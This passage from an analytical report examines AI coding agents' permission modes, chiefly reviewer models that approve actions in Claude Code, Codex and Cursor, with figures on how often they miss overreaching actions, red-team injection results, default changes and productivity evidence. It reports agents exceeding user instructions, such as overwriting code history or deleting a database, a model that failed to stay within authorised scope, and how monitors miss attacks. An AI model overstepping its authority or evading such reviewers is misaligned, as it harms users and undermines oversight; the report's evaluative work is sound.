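The last two rows come from the same evaluation. The miss rate rises when it includes attacks that delete or tamper with data. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly allowed these attacks because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. Even a vendor acting in good faith can therefore greatly lower its miss rate through its choice of what counts as harmful.

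The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday use because it comes from real overreach, but it is based on only about nine misses. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%. The cases also came from Anthropic's own employees, who had refused the action at the time or flagged it later. The sample would therefore exclude overreach that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for a reviewer to notice.

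In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, the reviewer took this as consent to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic tried rewriting the instructions but found no fix that was worth the extra needless blocks. The difficulty is that a short request leaves open how far the agent may go, which is also why clarifying questions are useful.

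Whether 17% is acceptable depends on what the reviewer replaces. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement on bypass mode but arguably worse for someone who carefully approves every action. By August, it was comparing the reviewer with typical users, and its paid testers had caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Both statements can be true, which implies that a default that helps most people could leave a careful minority less protected.

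Anthropic also paid outside companies to look for weaknesses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of these to strengthen the reviewer, the miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This is good evidence that the improvement extends to unfamiliar attacks. Apollo designed the attacks to make the reviewer fail, so the 7% doesn't predict how often it will miss something in ordinary work.

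Trajectory Labs, another company that Anthropic hired, tested resistance to hidden malicious instructions. It ran 72 scenarios ten times with each model.

| Agent | Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Three recent Claude models | Auto mode | 0% |
| Recent Claude models | None (bypass mode) | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | None (Full Access mode) | 19.03% |

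Anthropic presents this as a strength of auto mode, but the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it, so the test provides little evidence of what auto mode adds. It provides more evidence about Codex, where Auto-review prevented about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The comparison between the companies is also limited, because Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, without the protections built into either company's browser product, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

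The vendors ran or commissioned all of these tests, so none was fully independent. Most also used models that the vendors have since replaced. Auto-review ran on GPT-5.4 in April. Trębacz and colleagues found that more capable models were better at spotting risks and working out what the user intended, so current miss rates may be lower. But more capable agents may also attempt things that are harder to judge.

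### Delay and token costs

Each review happens before the action runs, so it holds up the agent. At an illustrative three seconds per review, the 720 reviews in OpenAI's snapshot would add 36 minutes of agent time. Anthropic has said only that the effect on delay, cost and token use "may" be small. (Tokens are the units of text by which vendors measure and charge for model use.) Each delay is far shorter than the time a person would take to notice most prompts, but a user who would have approved everything within a second could find auto mode slower than manual mode.

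Vendors limit the overhead mainly by reviewing fewer actions. Claude Code doesn't send ordinary file reads or edits inside the project to the reviewer, so most of the delay comes from shell commands and network requests. Cursor uses a small model for review and runs it in the same connection as the agent, which avoids a separate trip to a server. Gomes and McPeak were surprised to find that models with less reasoning were not always faster, because a model that had difficulty interpreting the policy or the action could take longer to reach a worse answer.

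Each check by Claude Code's own reviewer sends part of the conversation along with the proposed action, which uses tokens. Anthropic stopped charging Pro, Max and Team subscribers for these checks in August 2026. On Enterprise plans and pay-per-use accounts, separate reviewer calls still counted towards usage in late November. Anthropic has been moving the check into the agent's ordinary model requests, which eliminates the separate calls.

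### From an option to the default

When auto mode launched in March 2026, it was available only on Team plans and an administrator had to approve it first, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments. Mint's *Anthropic turns Claude Code's auto mode on by default* quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying in August that he and his team had used auto mode exclusively for many months.

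On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It justified the change by citing its safety tests and claiming that auto mode users at business customers proposed about 25% more code changes. Users who had already chosen another default kept it, though Claude Code might ask them once whether to switch. Users can return to Manual mode at any time, and Anthropic still recommends that they review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

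Large organisations moved more slowly. Many use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services, which got auto mode in early June, according to Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026). Customers first had to turn on a special setting to use it, but Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (2026) reported in July that they no longer needed to. Auto mode was still not the default, and Anthropic said in August that it would give administrators time to review the change.

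After the August change, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* documentation still listed Manual as the starting mode for Enterprise plans, customers who pay by use and the cloud services. The version available in late November lists auto mode as the starting mode for all three. Cloud customers went from having no access to auto mode to having it by default in less than six months. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law still start in Manual mode, as do sessions with no person present.

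Ganglani (2026) objects in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* that Anthropic made this last change quietly, and that teams who had never touched their settings might find that the agent no longer asked before running commands. Anthropic had said it would tell Enterprise administrators in advance, and Claude Code does show developers a notice at the top of the first session that the default starts in auto mode. But the notice appears only once, so it's easy to overlook. Whether the change weakened a team's protection depends on how carefully its members had been reading prompts, which few teams would know.

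In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, which affects many people who don't write code. The case for this wider change is weaker because, as Anthropic notes, its published safety data are specific to Claude Code. Actions in office work and email differ from shell commands, and people outside software caught much more overreach in Yan's experiment than the paid testers did in Anthropic's.

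### The box that Cursor ticked in advance

Cursor angered some existing users by the way it switched them to Auto-review. When the agent asked to run a command, the prompt included a pre-ticked box labelled "Enable Auto-review". Clicking "Run" approved the command and also changed the user's general setting to Auto-review.

In *Run mode not respected*, a June 2026 post on Cursor's forum, Paul_Boudreaux complained that this overrode a deliberate choice. He had set the agent to run only listed commands without asking, and argued that one approval in a chat window should never change that setting. A Cursor staff member replied that the box was "an intentional nudge", but accepted that it wasn't clear enough about consent. The staff member added that Auto-review approves only low-risk commands by itself, and that unticking the box once stops Cursor from ticking it again.

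In another thread, *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a user reported that the setting had changed at least ten times since 30 June. Cursor's staff explained that it changed whenever somebody approved a command without unticking the box, but another participant couldn't find the box. The user also said that one of the commands that ran without approval had led to the deletion of a database. This is a single account, and it doesn't establish what the command was or whether the reviewer judged it.

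Cursor's staff defended the design by saying that many users click "Run" on every command without thinking, so Auto-review is safer for them. They may well be right about safety, but if people approve prompts without reading them, their approval is poor evidence that they agreed to a permanent change in how the agent works. The least attentive users are the most likely to switch by accident, while those who chose stricter settings have to notice the box and refuse. Tang and colleagues found that people working alone avoided a website's preselected settings only a third of the time.

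Claude Code separates approving a command from switching modes. When auto mode is available, a prompt about a shell command includes the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode" alongside the ordinary "yes". This also encourages users to switch, but the ordinary "yes" approves only the command.

### Who decides now

Sandboxes and reviewer models reduce prompts for different reasons. A sandbox removes the need for a decision because a contained action can do little harm. With a reviewer model, the action still needs a decision, but the model makes it instead of the user. In OpenAI's snapshot, the same 720 actions wait for permission with or without Auto-review.

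For some users, the number of checks has gone up. Before the August change, about a quarter of Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. If the users who ran them accept auto mode, the reviewer will check actions that nobody checked before. Auto mode also sends the reviewer commands that users had exempted with very broad rules.

Auto mode also encourages Claude to carry on without asking what the user wants, and a reviewer can't fully replace those questions. The reviewer can block a deletion that the user didn't clearly request, but it has no reason to block a harmless feature that the user didn't want. The agent does defer less to the user on these questions, which will probably lead to wasted work.

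Some authority has also moved from the user to whoever writes the reviewer's rules. Codex users can approve a retry of one refused action, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. Anthropic's documentation describes a category of actions, including sending private data to outsiders, that the reviewer blocks whatever the user says. These rules protect users from their own careless approvals, but they may also stop a user who has a good reason to proceed.

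Vendors can change these rules with a software update. In March, Anthropic said its reviewer would block pushing code directly to a project's main branch. By November, the reviewer allowed these pushes by default, though it still checked what the code contained. Over the same period, the published list of blocked actions grew from "more than twenty" rules to more than 40. Users who want to decide on every push can add a rule that forces a prompt even in auto mode, but they first have to know that the default allows pushes to the main branch.

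Users can find it hard to tell how well the reviewer is working. Claude Code lists the actions it blocked, usually with only the name of the rule concerned. If the reviewer wrongly approves an action, the user finds out only by checking the work or noticing the damage, because the action runs like any other. Manual prompts at least gave users a chance to see each risky action beforehand, though many didn't take it.

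A reviewer also can't make up for an agent that often exceeds its instructions. If an agent attempts ten overreaching actions and the reviewer misses 17%, about two get through. If a new model attempts 50 in the same amount of work, more than eight get through, and the reviewer would have to cut its miss rate to 3.4% to keep the harm at the earlier level. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI already had sandboxes and a reviewer model by then. Trębacz and colleagues had warned that Auto-review was no defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

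## Whether fewer stops raise output

Users now answer far fewer prompts than in 2025, but they don't necessarily get more done. Vendors and researchers have measured four things, and each can improve without the next improving.

| Measure | What it counts | How it can rise without more useful work |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts avoided | Decisions the user no longer makes | The user may have answered each prompt within seconds |
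| Longer unattended runs | Time the agent works before it stops | The agent may work slowly or in the wrong direction |
| More code submitted | Proposed changes to a program | Colleagues may have to correct the code, or nobody may need it |
| More finished work of value | Software that people release and use | This is the aim, but few studies measure it |

### What longer runs are worth

In *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's site, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. How much more the agent gets done as a result depends on how long it used to wait at each stop. The table assumes that an agent used to work for five minutes between stops and now works for 45.

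| Wait at each stop | Share of time working, before | Share of time working, after | Extra work in the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 97% | 99.6% | 3% |
| 1 minute | 83% | 98% | 17% |
| 7.5 minutes | 40% | 86% | 114% |

The same ninefold increase more than doubles the agent's working time when the user is busy elsewhere, but adds almost nothing to it when the user is watching the screen. In this example, a 25% gain would require an average wait of about a minute and a half.

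In Anthropic's earlier data on turn length, the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Auto mode can't have caused that rise, because Anthropic didn't release it until March.

The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks it came not only from better models but also from users learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this happened because the number of users doubled and people went back from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. Turn length therefore depends partly on who is using the product and for what. It can also fall when the product improves, because a faster model finishes the same task sooner.

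### Fewer interventions inside Anthropic

Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, and Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled.

Fewer interventions could have helped the agent succeed, but it is at least as plausible that the agent improved and so needed less correction. Anthropic released several new models in that period, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. If the agent made 39% fewer mistakes and users stepped in once for each mistake, interventions would fall from 5.4 to 3.3 even if the agent stopped to ask as often as before. Staff may also have learned to write clearer requests.

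The two figures also cover different work, since the number of interventions is an average over sessions in general and the success rate is only for the hardest tasks. Claude itself judged which tasks were hardest and whether they succeeded. Anthropic didn't publish the success rates, so the doubling could be from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%.

### The claim of 25% more pull requests

When Anthropic announced the new default in August, it claimed that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans "ship about 25% more PRs" and attributed this to less overhead. A PR, or pull request, is a set of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check and merge into the project. Anthropic didn't describe the comparison group, the period or the method, or say whether it counted only merged PRs.

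Auto mode users may have been more productive to begin with. Suppose heavy users of Claude Code submit 20 pull requests a month and light users submit 10, whichever mode they choose. If heavy users make up 75% of auto mode users and 40% of everyone else, the two groups average 17.5 and 14 pull requests. Auto mode users then submit 25% more even though the mode has no effect.

Differences of this kind can be large. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its pull requests with AI. Before they adopted AI tools, the early adopters were already submitting more pull requests than other developers, by nearly two standard deviations.

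He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after adoption. But output across the company was also rising for other reasons, and the estimate depended heavily on how they adjusted for that rise.

| Comparison | Estimated increase in pull requests after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| The developer's own earlier output, allowing for one company-wide change when the target began | 42% |
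| The same, but also allowing for company-wide changes in every month | 22% |
| Only colleagues who had not yet adopted AI, by two methods | 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level |

These estimates are for adopting AI tools in general, not auto mode. But the same records can produce estimates from 14% to 42% depending on the method, so a figure of 25% with no stated method is hard to interpret.

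The claim could also understate the benefit of removing prompts, because Anthropic's comparison group may have included people in bypass mode, who already had almost none. Auto mode also discourages clarifying questions, so even if the 25% gain is real, an unknown share of it may have come from fewer questions rather than fewer permission prompts.

### Accounts from Nuro and Gusto

Vorwerck's article includes accounts from customers who use auto mode every day. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks on them when he needs to. One agent he started at 10 p.m. worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. Vorwerck doesn't say whether Nuro merged them or how long they took to review.

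Zhou says only auto mode makes this kind of work possible. Bypass mode can also run all night, but Nuro considered it too dangerous to allow. With manual approval, the first approval prompt after he left could have stopped the agent until morning, so nearly all of that night's work may have depended on auto mode.

His team's overnight agents work on tasks with a clear measure of success, such as reducing the errors that an evaluation finds in the driving system, so they can test each change and discard those that don't help. An agent designing a new feature has no such measure and could spend seven hours building something nobody wants.

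Martin Emde of Gusto says auto mode let his team remove repeated prompts and increase productivity. Work across several code repositories used to stall while the agent waited for access to folders. His colleague Chad Kunsman, whose sessions last about 20 minutes, calls auto mode "far faster than permission prompts", but he still approves each tool call by hand when he works on live infrastructure.

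Neither account measures output before and after the change. Gusto adopted auto mode partly for safety, because repeated prompts had been pushing engineers towards bypass mode. Engineers who had already switched their prompts off would have had no waiting time to save. Anthropic also chose which customers to feature, and it was unlikely to pick one that had found auto mode unhelpful.

### Developers can misjudge their own speed

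An experiment gives another reason to be careful with such accounts. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, gave 16 developers 246 tasks from projects they knew well and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they estimated that it had made them 20% faster.

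The researchers, from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, labelled screen recordings from 74 of the tasks to see how developers spent their time. With AI allowed, developers spent 4% of their time waiting for its output and 9% reviewing or correcting it. They were also idle somewhat more often than when it was not allowed.

Here the person was waiting for the AI, which is the reverse of a stop. The waiting was also too short to explain the slowdown. If the recordings were typical, tasks would still have taken about 14% longer with AI than without it, even with no waiting. Becker and colleagues found the effect of waiting unclear, but thought unreliable AI output probably did slow developers down. Developers accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated.

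These results are out of date because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. In a February 2026 update, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment that began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first experiment | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 who returned for the second | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
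| 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but considers the new data unreliable and likely to understate the gain. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble reporting how long each task took, because they worked on other things while the agents ran.

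### Whether the work moves to reviewers

Removing stops can save one person's time but use up another's. An author who avoids 15 prompts of 20 seconds each saves five minutes. If a colleague then needs six extra minutes to check the choices the agent made, the team loses a minute overall, even though the author may submit more pull requests.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer about doubled, because total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. The researchers' main estimate of the increase due to AI is smaller, at 1.46 times.

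The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The table applies those shares to 100 pull requests at the start and 310 at the end, assuming that the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold over the same period.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
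| A person reviewed it without writing a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. Automated reviewers checked many of these, and by the end they covered about 84% of all pull requests. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

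He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would miss defects that nobody had noticed yet and code that had become harder to maintain.

The study can't show that removing permission prompts caused any of this. Almost all of the study period came before auto mode, and the records measure how much developers used AI, not which permission mode they chose. The study does show that a team can double its pull requests while many more of them go without human review.

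Public code shows a similar lack of review. Amplifying's *Autonomy* (2026), an index of coding agents, looks for a human reviewer on pull requests that agents wrote and project teams merged. It found none for 54.5% of a sample of 268 between mid-July and mid-August 2026, compared with 44.3% of a sample of 230 from May and early June.

Each figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points from sampling alone, and the mix of agents also changed. The later data include the agent ZCode, which had a human reviewer on only 13.3% of its pull requests. For Claude Code, the share with a human reviewer rose from 33.3% to 44.4%. The second sample ended on 14 August, the day auto mode became the default on most paid plans, so it doesn't show the effect of that change. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026) describes its figures as only a proxy for what agents do. If a developer read an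 agent's code carefully and merged it without a formal review, the pull request would count as having no reviewer.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) likewise found that most open-source pull requests written by people with AI closed without an explicit review. But the use of AI may not be the reason. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, found that AI pull requests were less likely to get a human review than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for much of it. In He and colleagues' company, too, AI-written pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as the same author's other work.

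### From more code to more software

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that research output needn't have risen as much, because coding is only part of the job. He estimates that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

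In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed output further towards finished software. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, and matched people who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. They separated agents that a developer supervises in real time from agents that work alone until the task is done. The table gives the increase in output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

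| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Unsupervised agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured |

Together, the three kinds of tool raise commits by about 180% and releases by about 30%, but only the commits figure includes unsupervised agents. Without them, commits rise by about 140%, which is still far more than releases.

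Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If that earlier output grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the next stage grows by a factor of:

(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly the stage depends on the earlier output, and σ measures how easily that output can replace human effort. The paper's estimate of σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, doubling the amount of code increases the next stage's output by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code would increase it by only 26%, because people still have to test, review and combine the changes.

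If the model is right, removing stops from the coding stage will have a limited effect on finished work as long as the later stages still depend on people. But this is untested for unsupervised agents, which stop least. Demirer and colleagues couldn't measure releases for them because such agents can't publish a release themselves.

Releases are also an imperfect measure, since one may contain more improvements than another, and the study leaves out most software that companies build for their own use. Demirer and colleagues looked at use in four large software marketplaces. The number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four. Demirer advises companies to move resources to the later stages, such as merging, releasing and maintaining software (Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that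 translate to final outputs?*).

### An experiment that would settle it

None of the studies described here tested an agent on real work and changed only how often it stopped. Zhou, Roy and colleagues' test of scheduled checks came closest, but it used a simulated agent.

A better trial would randomly assign developers to manual approval or auto mode and give everyone the same model and sandbox. It would also have to separate the effect of permission prompts from that of clarifying questions. It could do this with four groups, pairing each permission mode with either the agent's normal instructions on asking questions or instructions to ask fewer. Developers who normally use bypass mode would need a separate analysis, because either mode would give them more checks than they are used to.

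The main outcome should be the amount of work that passes review and is still in use some months later, divided by the hours authors and reviewers spent on it. The researchers would also have to record any damage the agents did. The trial should last several months, because the gains in He and colleagues' study were still growing nine months after adoption.

METR's experience suggests assigning each developer to one mode for all their work, so that they can't hold back tasks they would rather do in the other mode. METR notes that people are more likely to refuse to take part in this kind of trial, and that it needs a larger sample. If developers' monthly output has a standard deviation as large as its average, a trial with two groups would need about 250 developers in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% difference. Detecting a 10% difference would take nearly 1,600 in each. Adjusting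 for each person's earlier output would reduce these numbers.

A vendor could run such a trial by turning on a new default for randomly chosen organisations a few months before the rest. Assigning whole organisations would also capture the effect on reviewers, who would otherwise receive work from both groups. However, the trial would need more developers, because colleagues' output tends to rise and fall together. If the organisations in auto mode submitted 25% more pull requests but finished no more work per hour of everyone's time, the time saved by fewer prompts would have gone into checking and correcting the extra code.
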